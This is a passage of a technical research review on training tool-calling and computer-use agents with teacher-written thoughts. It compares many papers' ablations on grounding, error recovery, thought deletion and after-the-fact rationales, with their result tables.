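Qwen3.5 models can think before they answer, and users can switch this off. An answer in the forum thread *Warning while serving Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-FP8* describes the setting in vLLM, the program Lù and Reddy used to run their models. Lù and Reddy don't report whether they switched thinking off, or how often the student trained without thoughts still wrote its own. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response left room for it to do so.

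If this student did keep thinking, the 7.9-point drop measures the advantage of the teacher's thoughts over the student's own. If it stopped, as some of Twist and colleagues' models did, the drop also includes the effect of losing the thinking that may have helped the base model reach 31.0%. Training on bare calls could then have made the student's calls much better while barely changing its score. For example, if it gained 8 points from better calls and lost 5 because it no longer thought, its score would rise by only 3.

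In that case, the experiment overstates how much useful information the teacher's thoughts contained. Counting the steps at which each student wrote a thought would help settle this. Lù and Reddy also suggest, as future work, replacing the teacher's thoughts with ones written by the student while keeping the correct actions. A student trained this way would still write thoughts, but would not learn from the teacher's. If it also reached about 41.5%, the teacher's particular thoughts would not be essential.

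### Reasoning the teacher didn't write down

Gemini 3 Pro can reason internally before it writes its visible thoughts. The experiments above used a teacher with a reduced budget for this hidden reasoning. When Lù and Reddy gave the teacher a high budget instead, its visible thoughts did not get longer, and the student trained on them completed 24.4% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 41.5% under the reduced budget.

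That gap is about five standard errors. The student also scored 9.2 points lower than the one trained on the reduced-budget data with no thoughts. The amount of data can't explain much of this, because the two teachers produced similar numbers of training examples (15,351 and 16,353).

Because of this result, Lù and Reddy suspect that a teacher with a high budget writes down only a summary of its reasoning. For the flight request, it might write only "I will search for Friday's flights," so the student would see the right call but not the calculation behind it. Their other suggestion, that shorter thoughts are easier to learn from, doesn't fit this result, since the visible thoughts weren't longer than before.

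The calls may have differed too. The teacher completed an average of 72% of its own tasks with the high budget and 77% with the reduced one, and with the high budget it may have taken less useful routes even when it succeeded. Changing the teacher can also have a large effect, even when both teachers have reduced budgets and the student learns from thoughts each time. Under those conditions, an older Qwen student scored 36.2% after training on data from Gemini 3 Pro and 27.0% after training on data from the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

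Training another student on the high-budget data with the thoughts deleted would help to separate these explanations. A score near 33.6% would mean that the high-budget thoughts were lowering the score, while one near 24.4% would suggest that the calls were.

### Clicking and planning on a screen

Lù and Reddy's agent can copy an element's identifier from the text outline of the page. Many other agents see only a screenshot, so they have to specify a click by its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Finding these coordinates is called grounding. Reasoning in words can help a model decide which button to press, but it helps much less with working out that the button is 412 pixels from the left.

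In *Aguvis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an early agent of this kind in two stages, first on grounding and then on planning and reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the agent's thoughts, which they called an "inner monologue", after being shown the action. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) likewise has a model write an inner monologue for actions already extracted from screen recordings.

The thoughts in *Aguvis* averaged 56 tokens per step in one version of the data and 85 in another. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used longer thoughts, averaging 210 tokens, and tested how they affected grounding. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images, on data from the same 81,000 steps. One learned to write the thought and then the action, another only the action, and the third only to find the coordinates of a described element.

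On ScreenSpot-v2, a grounding test, the student trained with long thoughts did substantially worse than the base model. The action-only student did slightly worse than the base model, and the coordinates-only student did somewhat better. Training with long thoughts therefore harmed grounding much more than training without them, the opposite of Lù and Reddy's result for whole web tasks.

Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as responses got longer, both before and after training. This pattern alone doesn't show that length causes errors, because harder targets may prompt longer responses. The comparison between the three students is better evidence because they all took the same test.

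*UI-AGILE* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train screen agents. In its experiments, models that went straight to the action were slightly better at grounding but much worse at general agent tasks than models that wrote elaborate thoughts, which took twice as long to train. As a compromise, the paper uses a simpler form of thinking.

Yang and colleagues looked for a different compromise. They trained on each example both with and without its thought, and they gave action tokens twice the weight of thought tokens in the loss, and coordinate tokens four times the weight. Suppose a response has 210 thought tokens, 40 action tokens and 10 coordinate tokens. The coordinates' share of the total weight then rises from

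10/260 ≈ 4% to (4 × 10)/(210 + 2 × 40 + 4 × 10) ≈ 12%.

The finished 8-billion-parameter agent completed 42.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a test on a working phone system, compared with 30.4% for its base model. The training also included data filtering and reinforcement learning, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of the thoughts.

Even within grounding, whether thinking helps depends on the instruction. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested three existing models with thinking switched on and off. Thinking could mislead them when the instruction named the target directly. When the instruction located the target relative to another element, such as the button to the left of a search box, thinking helped two models. It hurt the third on both kinds of instruction. That model had been trained to give coordinates directly and was already the best at relative instructions, with 65.8% correct against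 45.0% and 35.0% for the others. Because these models differ in more than their training on thoughts, the result shows only that a model can do well on such instructions without writing out its reasoning.

Tests that score one step at a time may also miss some of the benefit of thinking. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (2025) compared versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning improved results only marginally on two tests with fixed screens. One was AndroidControl, where Yang and colleagues later found errors in roughly 20% of the action types and coordinates.

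Step-by-step tests usually accept only the original demonstrator's action, even if others would work. An agent that chose the demonstrated action 60% of the time and another valid one 15% of the time would be right 75% of the time but score 60%. If thinking leads an agent to choose more of these alternatives, a step-by-step test will count them as errors, while a test of the whole task, such as WebArena, can credit the agent for reaching the goal.

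## Recovery from failed calls

In the flight example, the first search fails because the tool accepts only airport codes. To recover, the student has to work out which two arguments caused the error, replace them with airport codes and keep the date unchanged. A thought seems more useful here than anywhere else in the trajectory, because the next call depends on diagnosing the error. But two literature searches found no study that deletes only the thoughts and then counts how many failed calls the student repairs. The closest experiments also delete the repaired calls, or swap one kind of thought for another.

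### What the error message already provides

However, a student could learn to go straight from the error message to "OSL" without a thought, since the message is already in the context. A message such as "Error 400" would be harder to act on. The problem could be the date format, the city names or a service outage, and a thought would give the student room to consider each.

Models rely on past error messages. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) tested search agents that drop old results from their context to save space. When the agents also dropped past error messages, their error rate in opening pages rose from 18.6% to 22.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 20.4% to 24.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

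*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) reports a smaller test on an agent whose last command had failed. When the agent could see the error message, it went straight to an edit in all nine trials. When the message was hidden, it ran another command in all nine and got the same error. The test shows that the message matters, but the agent still wrote a new thought before each call, so we can't tell whether the message would be enough without one.

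### Experiments that remove the whole repair

Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, studied what students learn from corrected mistakes. They had GPT-4o invent text environments and play both the game master and the player, with at least two mistakes and corrections in each trajectory. They then trained LLaMA-3-8B on the player's thoughts and actions, leaving the mistaken turns out of the loss. The student therefore had the mistakes in its context but wasn't trained to make them.

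In one ablation, Fu and colleagues also left the correcting turns out of the loss, so the student no longer learned to write the thought or the repaired action, though both stayed in its context. Its success rate on ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, fell from 7.7% to 4.4%, which they describe as a drop of about 43% (in relative terms). Judging by the percentages, the test probably had 90 tasks and the student completed four instead of seven, a difference that could easily be chance. The progress rate, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, fell from 33.1% to 22.7%.

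The table gives simple averages over all five of their tests, for students trained on 8,000 examples.

| Mistakes | Corrections | Success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| in context only | learned | 24.0% | 42.0% |
| in context only | in context only | 19.9% | 36.1% |
| absent | absent | 19.4% | 35.2% |
| learned | learned | 13.9% | 28.2% |

Success fell on all five tests when the student wasn't trained to write the corrections. Seeing them without being trained to write them was hardly better than having none in the data. Training the student to write the mistakes did the most harm, which is a good reason to leave the "Oslo" call out of the loss.

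One of Fu and colleagues' examples suggests that writing thoughts isn't enough for recovery. In a text adventure, an earlier agent called Agent-FLAN wrongly acted as if it were outside a cell. It tried to go to the cell, failed, requested a list of valid actions and then tried the same move again. The AgentRefine student tried other actions instead. Both agents were trained on thoughts and write them, but only AgentRefine's training data deliberately included corrections. The rest of their training data also differed, so this example is only an illustration.

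In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) present ToolMaster, a method in which the student tries out the tools before it starts the task, then corrects itself as it works. In an ablation, they removed all the self-correction steps from the fine-tuning data, including the thoughts and repaired calls in those steps, but kept the thoughts elsewhere in the trajectories. Average success on StableToolBench fell from 59.7% to 56.2%, and success on the hardest set fell from 57.4% to 50.8%.

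Gao and colleagues conclude that self-correction helps most on difficult tasks. The percentages imply that the hardest set has only 61 requests, so the drop there is four requests. The drop in the average is about 1.3 standard errors if the two students' results are independent. These results are weak evidence of a benefit from learning repairs.

In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) added two kinds of error to conversations in which a language model simulates the tools. In the first, the user leaves out necessary information or asks for something the tools can't do, and the assistant asks for clarification. In the second, the assistant makes a wrong call, receives an error message and corrects the call. In one example, the assistant logs a calorie intake of 0, the tool replies that the count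 should reflect the actual intake, and the assistant sends 2,120.

A student model trained on 2,000 conversations scored 28.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks with tool errors added to its training data and 23.8% without them, a gap of about two standard errors. The printed examples contain no thoughts, so the corrected call directly follows the error message. If the added errors contributed to the gain, students can learn something useful from repaired calls without the teacher's thoughts.

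However, the error messages in this data are unusually helpful, because a language model compared the wrong call with the right one and wrote each message as a hint. Real tools often return much less information. BFCL also scores whole conversations, so the gain may include improvements other than better recovery from failed calls.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) measured recovery directly and found a far larger effect. It compared two computer-use agents trained on the same number of tokens. The agent whose data included recoveries repaired 10.33% of the test failures, while the agent trained only on clean demonstrations repaired 0.35%. The second agent still recognized errors in 22.2% of cases, compared with 31.9% for the first, so an agent can notice an error and still not know how to fix it.

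In the same experiments, a third agent learned directly from recoveries that had relied on diagnostic hints, and it repaired only 7.4% of failures without hints. A student trained on very informative error messages might likewise do badly when a tool returns only "Error 400".

Training a student model on failures without recoveries doesn't seem to help much. *PALADIN* (2025) reports that agents trained this way tended to retry once and often didn't recognize when they needed to change the plan or switch tools.

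None of these experiments tests the thoughts within a repair, because none keeps the repaired call while deleting its thought. The full effect of learning from repairs has two parts:

score(thought and repair) − score(neither) = [score(thought and repair) − score(repair only)] + [score(repair only) − score(neither)].

Measuring what the thoughts add requires deleting them while keeping the calls. In the flight example, deleting the whole second attempt removes both the explanation that the tool needs airport codes and the call that contains "OSL". If the student then fails to recover, it may have needed only the call. Fu and colleagues have not tested this, but they could by deleting the thoughts from their correcting turns and training on the actions alone.

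### Reflective thoughts in place of short ones

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) left the actions unchanged and varied the thoughts. The team recorded people using computers and deliberately kept recordings that contained mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote a thought for each recorded action, comparing the screenshots before and after each step and explaining any mistake. The team didn't train on the mistaken steps, but later thoughts could refer to them and explain how to recover.

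They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on about 17,000 of these trajectories. With the reflective thoughts, the student completed 15.3% of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. With shorter thoughts, like those in *Aguvis*, it completed 11.5%, a gap of about 1.5 standard errors. The team suspects the gain comes from better self-correction, but they didn't count corrections in this experiment. The reflective thoughts also include more planning and more notes on earlier steps, either of which could help even when there is no mistake to correct.

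This comparison can't show how well the student would recover with no thoughts at all. Training on the actions alone gave a 4.4% success rate with 27,000 trajectories, while the finished method reached 18.5% with about the same number. But the finished method also changed how earlier steps are presented to the model and added other kinds of training data, so the thoughts may account for only part of the difference.

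OpenCUA also tested a student trained with thoughts by having it act without writing them, which is rarely done for tool-calling models. The training mixture included examples in this format, with only a brief description of the action. The student completed 16.9% of the tasks this way and 18.5% when it wrote reflective thoughts. The difference is well within chance, and the result fits the training-aid view, at least for overall success. It doesn't show whether the student repaired fewer mistakes when it didn't reflect, because successful tasks may not have required many repairs.

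### Earlier thoughts as memory

Earlier thoughts can also serve as notes for later calls. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the value of stored thoughts by deleting them while an agent was running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. They kept the agent's past calls and results in the context.

They compared three versions on 80 tasks, 20 from each of four areas. One kept all past thoughts and another deleted them all. The third deleted the most predictable 80% of the passages in each thought, as judged by a smaller model. The table shows the average reward, multiplied by 100.

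| Tasks | All thoughts kept | All past thoughts deleted | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 69.1 | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Office | 78.9 | 82.0 | 81.1 |
| Security | 44.2 | 67.4 | 72.0 |
| Web | 58.5 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| Average | 62.7 | 71.8 | 73.8 |

Deleting every past thought raised the average reward from 0.627 to 0.718, and selective deletion raised it to 0.738. The agent evidently didn't need most of its old thoughts to do well on these tasks, but it is less clear that they were harmful. Security tasks account for almost two thirds of the gain from full deletion, and code tasks for almost none of it. Even deleting a random 5% of the thought tokens raised the Security score by 20 points, so the Security baseline may have been low for a reason unrelated to memory.

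Results on the full set of 260 tasks support this caution. Selective deletion raised the average reward from 0.699 to 0.718, but the whole gain came from the Security tasks. On the other 200 tasks, the average reward fell by about 0.044. The three versions therefore provide good evidence that agents can discard many old thoughts, but weak evidence that they benefit from doing so.

The agent lost its past thoughts but could still write a new one before each call, so the experiment doesn't show that it can choose its next call without thinking. Before its third call, for example, it could use the new thought to work out again what the two deleted ones had said. In one test on an unfinished office task, deleting all past thoughts made the agent write about four times as much new reasoning, and its score still fell from 0.872 to 0.815.

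The agent's most recent thought mattered most. In a related test, the agent scored 0.872 both with all its past thoughts and with only the latest one. Deleting only the latest thought lowered the score to 0.760, and deleting all of them lowered it to 0.675. In a separate case, the agent had already saved its code to disk, and deleting its thoughts left the score unchanged at 0.759.

Wang, Luo and colleagues conclude that a thought becomes replaceable once its conclusion is recorded in a call, a file or a tool result. When a conclusion existed only in a thought, the agent later had to reason again or change its plan in 67% of cases, compared with 36% when the conclusion was also recorded elsewhere. The difference falls to about 20 percentage points when cases are compared within the same task (95% confidence interval 1 to 37).

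*OpenCUA* also suggests that old thoughts can often be dropped, since keeping them in the history worked no better than keeping a short description of each past action.

These tests used models that had already learned to think before acting. They don't show what a student would learn from training data with the old thoughts missing, or whether it could recover from an error without writing a new thought.

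### A test that counts repairs

An existing dataset could supply the missing measurement. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger*, took correct trajectories and broke one call in each, for example by corrupting an argument or substituting another tool. A language model simulated the error message. Given both the broken and correct calls, it then wrote a reflection on the mistake, which human annotators edited. Each of the roughly 5,000 training examples contains the wrong call, the error message, the reflection and the corrected call.

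Each of the roughly 1,000 test examples ends with an error message, and the score is the share of failed calls that the model repairs. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Repaired on the first try | Repaired at least once in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| None, with a prompt for self-correction | 1.5% | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.2% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 26.4% |

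Both kinds of training helped more than the prompt alone. But every trained student in the table learned from reflections and corrected calls together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. To test this, Su and colleagues could delete the reflections and fine-tune a second student on the corrected calls alone. They could also run the comparison with reinforcement learning, because their reward can already score examples without a reference reflection.

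The test should give both students the same failed calls. If each repaired only its own mistakes, the better student might have fewer but harder ones left, which could make its repair rate look worse. Training should show both students the same mistakes without training them to produce those mistakes. A third run should again test the thought-trained student without its thoughts.

The test would be more informative if it varied the error messages. The same failed flight search could return "Error 400", a message that names the faulty arguments, or a hint that includes the code "OSL". If thoughts help students diagnose errors, the gap between students trained with and without them should be largest for the vaguest message that still allows a repair, and should shrink as the message gives more of the answer. If the gap stays the same, the benefit probably comes from something other than diagnosis.

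The number of test cases also matters. At a repair rate of about 3%, 1,000 failures produce only about 30 repairs. Two students' repair rates would have to differ by about 1.6 percentage points before the gap exceeded two standard errors. Qwen3-4B would provide more repairs to compare, since it repaired 9.6% of the failures on the first try without extra training.

Some failures also require a response other than correcting an argument. *Bench2Robust* (2026) controls whether an agent has to retry the same tool, switch to another or accept that no tool will work. A student that always retries would do well on the first kind of failure and badly on the last, so each kind should be scored separately.

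## Thoughts written after the call was known

Dang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write thoughts for correct calls from ToolACE, so the thoughts in their dataset, ToolGT, can't have caused those calls. Students trained on these thoughts scored an average of 2.9 points higher on BFCL than students trained on the calls alone. Nearly all of this gain came from better decisions about whether to call a tool, and the calls themselves were about as accurate without the thoughts.

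### The ToolGT experiment

Dang and colleagues turned 11,300 ToolACE conversations into 11,488 single-turn examples. They told GPT-4o-mini to follow the seven-step template and "pretend" not to know the answer. A thought passed the filter if a model given the thought produced the original call, or one that a language model judged an acceptable replacement. About 94% of the examples (10,830) passed.

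Four base models were trained on bare calls, free-form thoughts or templated thoughts. GPT-4o-mini was given the correct call before writing either kind of thought. The last three columns of the table show BFCL results separately for calls on expert-written requests, calls on Live requests, and decisions about whether to call a tool.

| Base model | Training | BFCL | Nexus | Expert-written calls | Live calls | Whether to call |
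|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | bare calls | 72.16 | 29.82 | 87.22 | 63.22 | 59.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | free-form thoughts | 74.74 | 30.19 | 82.70 | 63.14 | 75.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | templated thoughts | 75.28 | 30.23 | 84.61 | 63.68 | 75.61 |
| Mistral-7B | bare calls | 66.51 | 21.78 | 83.39 | 64.27 | 46.45 |
| Mistral-7B | free-form thoughts | 69.16 | 20.55 | 79.39 | 59.02 | 64.10 |
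| Mistral-7B | templated thoughts | 71.40 | 23.17 | 81.22 | 59.92 | 70.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | bare calls | 76.44 | 26.46 | 85.04 | 63.82 | 77.51 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | free-form thoughts | 77.72 | 31.00 | 84.52 | 68.92 | 77.60 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | templated thoughts | 78.63 | 32.46 | 86.78 | 68.54 | 78.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | bare calls | 78.61 | 35.72 | 88.09 | 67.19 | 77.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | free-form thoughts | 79.46 | 35.85 | 87.04 | 68.83 | 79.32 |
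| Qwen-2.5-14B | templated thoughts | 79.83 | 37.05 | 88.70 | 69.22 | 79.24 |

Templated thoughts raised the BFCL score of every model. For the two smallest models, the whole gain came from the last column, where Llama gained 15.8 points and Mistral-7B 23.6. Across the expert-written and Live requests together, templated thoughts lowered call accuracy by 1.0 point for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral-7B, but raised it by 3.3 for Nemo and 1.4 for Qwen, an average gain of 0.1 points. Each of the 3.3-point changes is more than two and a half standard errors, so the models may really differ in whether thoughts help them write a call. Free-form thoughts lowered call accuracy by an average of 1.0 point.

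Part of the gain in the last column only recovers what training on bare calls had lost. Mistral-7B scored 64.27 on those tests before any training and 46.45 after bare-call training. The template requires the student to consider whether any tool fits, and a thought gives it a place to do so. But models can also benefit from the template without writing out a thought. When Dang and colleagues put it in the prompt of a version of GPT-4o that outputs only calls, the model's score on whether to call rose from 67.32 to 84.78, while its accuracy on Live calls fell from 69.81 to 66.51. This is much the same pattern as in the trained Mistral-7B, although GPT-4o wrote no thoughts and received no further training.

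On Nexus, free-form thoughts lowered Mistral-7B's score from 21.78 to 20.55. Dang and colleagues suggest that unguided reasoning may hinder generalization, but the percentages imply that the model got only 12 fewer of 692 items right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nemo got 32 more right with templated thoughts, and 23 of those involved one set of tools for searching a database of software vulnerabilities.

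The size of Llama's gain depends on which baseline we use. The paper gives two scores for Llama trained on bare calls, 69.73 in the main comparison and 62.76 in a comparison of templates. Llama trained on templated thoughts scored 74.10, so the gain is either 4.4 or 11.3 points. All three scores weight each test item equally, unlike the BFCL column above. The two baselines may differ because the first was trained on all the ToolACE examples and the second only on those that passed the filter. But Mistral-7B has the same bare-call score, 64.65, in both comparisons, which counts against this explanation.

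The comparison of templates also suggests that bare-call scores are unstable. Dang and colleagues tried two other templates, and a different number of examples passed the filter with each. Mistral-7B's bare-call score was 66.44 with one and 47.73 with the other, even though a bare-call student is trained without the thoughts. The choice of examples, or chance in training, can evidently matter more than the thoughts.

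Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from training on bare calls, which raised the average BFCL score by 8.5 points. Adding templated thoughts raised it by another 2.9. Mistral-7B still seems to have learned something about writing thoughts from the templated examples. Before training, it scored 57.55 when it made the call directly and only 46.88 when prompted to follow the template, partly because it struggled with the format. After training on templated thoughts, it scored 71.40.

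### What the filter lets through

The template's sixth step is to draft the call, so a thought can pass the filter just by containing the answer. If the thought ends in the right draft, a model that reads it can copy that draft, however poor the other steps are. In the report's notation, p(y | x, r) is close to 1 whenever the thought r contains the call y. Passing the filter is therefore no evidence that the earlier steps lead to the call.

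The pass rates are consistent with this. The template that asks for a draft had a pass rate of 94%, compared with 90% and 81% for the two that don't ask for one as a separate step. The fuller template might also produce better reasoning, and its students were the best overall. The draft itself may also help, since it gives the student a first attempt at the call and more tokens to train on.

The training example that Dang and colleagues print shows that unsupported assumptions can end up in the training data. A user asks for the top market trends in the US but doesn't give the type of trend, which the tool requires. GPT-4o-mini's thought acknowledges this and continues, "I will assume a common type of trend like 'MARKET_INDEXES'". It then drafts the whole call and approves it, although the prompt in the same example tells the student to point out missing parameters. GPT-4o-mini had the reference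 call, which contained MARKET_INDEXES, so it justified that value even though nothing in the request supports it.

A stricter filter would remove the answer from a thought before testing the thought. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, did this for explanations of human ratings, such as a score of 2 out of 5 for the complexity of a short story. They deleted every explicit mention of the rating and kept the explanation only if another model could still work out the rating. They used these explanations to write clearer rating guidelines, not to train students. The new guidelines brought models' ratings closer to people's on all three tasks, but guidelines based on reasoning written before the rating did better on two of them.

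This filter is harder to apply to tool calls. Deleting the draft from the market example would still leave MARKET_INDEXES in the step before it. Deleting every value that appears in the call would ruin good thoughts, because "Friday is 2026-03-06" is both the result of the calculation and the value in the call. A simpler check is whether the filter's model produces the right call without the thought.

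### How an explanation can inform a student

A thought that explains a known call can still help a student decide on the same call. The argument has four steps:

1. The writing model sees the request x and the call y, and writes the thought r. The call is already fixed, so r is a gloss.
2. The training text puts r before y. While the student learns to write r, it has only x and the earlier tokens of r to go on.
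3. The student can therefore learn to write the parts of r that follow from the request and the steps so far. "Today is Tuesday 3 March, so Friday is 2026-03-06" is learnable, because the date follows from the calendar.
4. When the student handles a new request, no call exists yet. It works out the date in its thought and copies it into the call, so a different date in the thought would produce a different call.

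A thought written to explain a call that was already known can therefore help the student decide which call to make, provided that its steps lead from the request to the call and the student can follow them without knowing the call in advance.

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging such thoughts. Suppose a model reasons forward, without seeing the answer, and we keep only the occasions on which it reaches the right call y. The thoughts we keep then have the probabilities

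p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x).

If a model that sees the answer wrote thoughts with exactly the same probabilities as successful forward reasoning, the two kinds of thoughts would be indistinguishable, so whether the thought or the call came first would make no difference to the student's training.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues collected their main set of thoughts by the forward route. They had a reasoning model rate each text up to 16 times and kept the first thought that led to the human rating. This takes many tries when the model is rarely right. If it is right 5% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, so about 44% of such examples would be lost. Showing the model the answer produces a thought for every example, including the hardest.

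The student trained on these thoughts produced ratings with an average rank correlation of 0.281 with human ratings, compared with 0.191 for the student trained on the ratings alone and 0.197 for the untrained model. The base model already reasons before it answers, so the student trained on ratings alone may have done worse partly because it stopped doing so.

The objection to thoughts written after the call is known is that they may differ from what a model would write while correctly working out the call. The model can skip the hard step. It can also present a guess as an inference, as in the market example, where a model without the answer might have chosen another type of trend or asked the user. A student trained on that thought learns to assume a value confidently. Training on the call alone would teach the same guess, so the thought may do no extra harm there, but it doesn't help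 either.

A weaker objection is that the thoughts may be only a training aid. ToolGT can't rule this out, because Dang and colleagues didn't test their thought-trained students without the thoughts.

### How seeing the answer changes the reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a known answer shapes a thought. They used people's questions to chatbots, not tool calls. One of their measures, trajectory anchoring, compares a model's uncertainty about each token of the thought without and with the answer in view:

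(1/n) Σ [H(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | x, y, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)].

Here n is the number of tokens in the thought, and H is entropy, which is zero when the next token is certain and large when many tokens are about equally likely. A high value means that the answer determines choices that a student would have to make without seeing the answer.

Another measure, probabilistic anchoring, is the share of the model's uncertainty about the answer that the thought removes:

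[log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)] / [−log p(y | x)].

The numerator is the quantity used earlier in this report to measure how much information a thought carries about the call. Peng and colleagues expect valid reasoning to score above zero but treat a very high score as a sign that the thought simply encodes the answer. This is a poor guide for tool calls, because a sound date calculation should make the date in the call almost certain. Trajectory anchoring is more useful. After "Today is Tuesday 3 March, so Friday is", a capable model can predict the date whether or not it is given the call. After "I will assume a common type of trend like", it may need the call to predict what comes next.

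Telling the writing model to hide the answer made its thoughts depend on the answer more. Trajectory anchoring, a measure of this dependence, rose from 47.5 to 52.5 with an instruction not to reveal the answer until the end, and to 52.7 with a sterner instruction. The thoughts contained slightly fewer of the answer's words, however. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people told not to think of a white bear think of one. ToolGT's instruction to "pretend" is similar and may have had the same effect, but Dang and colleagues didn't measure it.

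Peng and colleagues had more success with an outline. The model first lists the reasoning steps by type, such as planning or inference, without any specific values, and then writes the full thought from the list. This lowered trajectory anchoring to 33.3. ToolGT's template also fixes the steps in advance, but unlike the outline, it doesn't exclude the answer. Fixing the steps may be one reason templated thoughts beat free-form ones on both tests for all four models, though several of the gaps are tiny.

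The outline also produced better students. Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, after training on ordinary after-the-fact thoughts and 56.3 with the outline. In a separate comparison on 16,000 queries, the score was 44.0 with ordinary after-the-fact thoughts, 45.2 with forward reasoning and 48.2 with the outline. With another teacher, the scores were 35.4, 37.8 and 39.6. Letting the teacher see the answer therefore lowered scores by one or two points, but the outline more than made up for the loss.

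The damage looks much greater on AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition maths problems. Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% before training and 33.3% after training on ordinary after-the-fact thoughts. Peng and colleagues think these thoughts teach a confident style that doesn't explore alternatives and fails on unfamiliar problems. They also note the training data had no comparable maths. They give no AIME score for a student trained on forward reasoning, so the drop may come largely from fine-tuning a reasoning model on chatbot questions of any kind. The outline raised the score to 40.0%, which is only two more problems.

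How often the writing model sees the answer may also matter. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) trained three small student models on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The students did worse with thoughts written by a teacher that saw the answer to every question than with ordinary forward thoughts. They did better when the teacher first reasoned without the answer and saw it only after getting a question wrong, so it could continue its thought and correct the mistake. The gain was small, from an average of 51.6% to 52.5%, and it disappeared when the students had less room to think.

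The same method would suit tool calls. The teacher would first write its own thought and call, then write a thought for the known call only if its own attempt failed. ToolGT instead showed GPT-4o-mini the call in every example, and most of AgentBank's thoughts were also written for known actions.

### Thoughts that don't fit the request

If ToolGT's thoughts help by leading the student to the right call, thoughts taken from other requests shouldn't help. Dang and colleagues didn't train a student on these mismatched thoughts, and the closest experiments use other tasks.

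Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each thought was the log of a search algorithm exploring the maze. In one version of the data, they paired each maze and its correct path with the log from a different maze.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses school maths problems to test thoughts that were rewritten to be of little use to a student model. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, Lin, Patel and Constantinides (2025) paired thoughts about faults in industrial machines with wrong answers. Wadhwa and colleagues took thoughts about everyday knowledge that a model had written when given the correct answer, shuffled their words, and placed the shuffled thoughts before or after the answer.

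The table gives accuracy in percent. The everyday-knowledge figures are averages over three students and three sets of questions.

| Task | No thoughts | Intact thoughts | Altered thoughts | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | swapped between mazes |
| School maths, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.1 | 74.9 | 13.6 | rewritten to be unhelpful |
| Machine faults, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9 | 51.1 | 37.8 | paired with wrong answers |
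| Machine faults, Ministral-8B | 51.8 | 44.0 | 22.7 | paired with wrong answers |
| Everyday knowledge, thought first | 64.9 | 69.9 | 32.7 | words shuffled |
| Everyday knowledge, answer first | 64.9 | 73.2 | 72.0 | words shuffled |

In the mazes, swapped logs that had nothing to do with the maze at hand were as good as the right ones and far better than no thoughts at all. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the swapped share grew. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. One explanation is that a student can learn to use thoughts that are always relevant, or to ignore thoughts that never are, but has trouble when it can't tell which kind it has. They report largely similar results from fine-tuning an existing 8-billion-parameter model.

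On maths, by contrast, the rewritten thoughts were only slightly better than no thoughts. A maths problem often takes several steps, each needing the result of the one before, and a small model may be unable to do them all without writing the results down.

The machine-fault experiment is less informative than it looks, because the altered data taught the students wrong answers. They would probably have done badly even if they had ignored the thoughts. The comparison with training on no thoughts is more useful. Removing the thoughts lowered Llama's score by 5 points and raised Ministral's by 8, and with 2,667 test questions, neither change is likely to be due to chance.

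Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, avoided the wrong-answer problem by training students only on correct answers. The students learned to answer questions about a passage from examples whose thoughts cited either the right fact or a wrong one. The wrong thoughts didn't necessarily lower accuracy. One question asked where a man was employed while he also worked at a certain university. The student's thought cited a job at an air force college from years earlier, but its answer correctly named a museum. The answer can't have come from the thought, so here the thought wasn't even a good explanation of the answer.

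Bhambri and colleagues also found that larger students did best when they trained on DeepSeek-R1's own long thoughts, and less well on explanations of those thoughts that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards. The explanations were also shorter and clearer, so their origin may not explain the difference.

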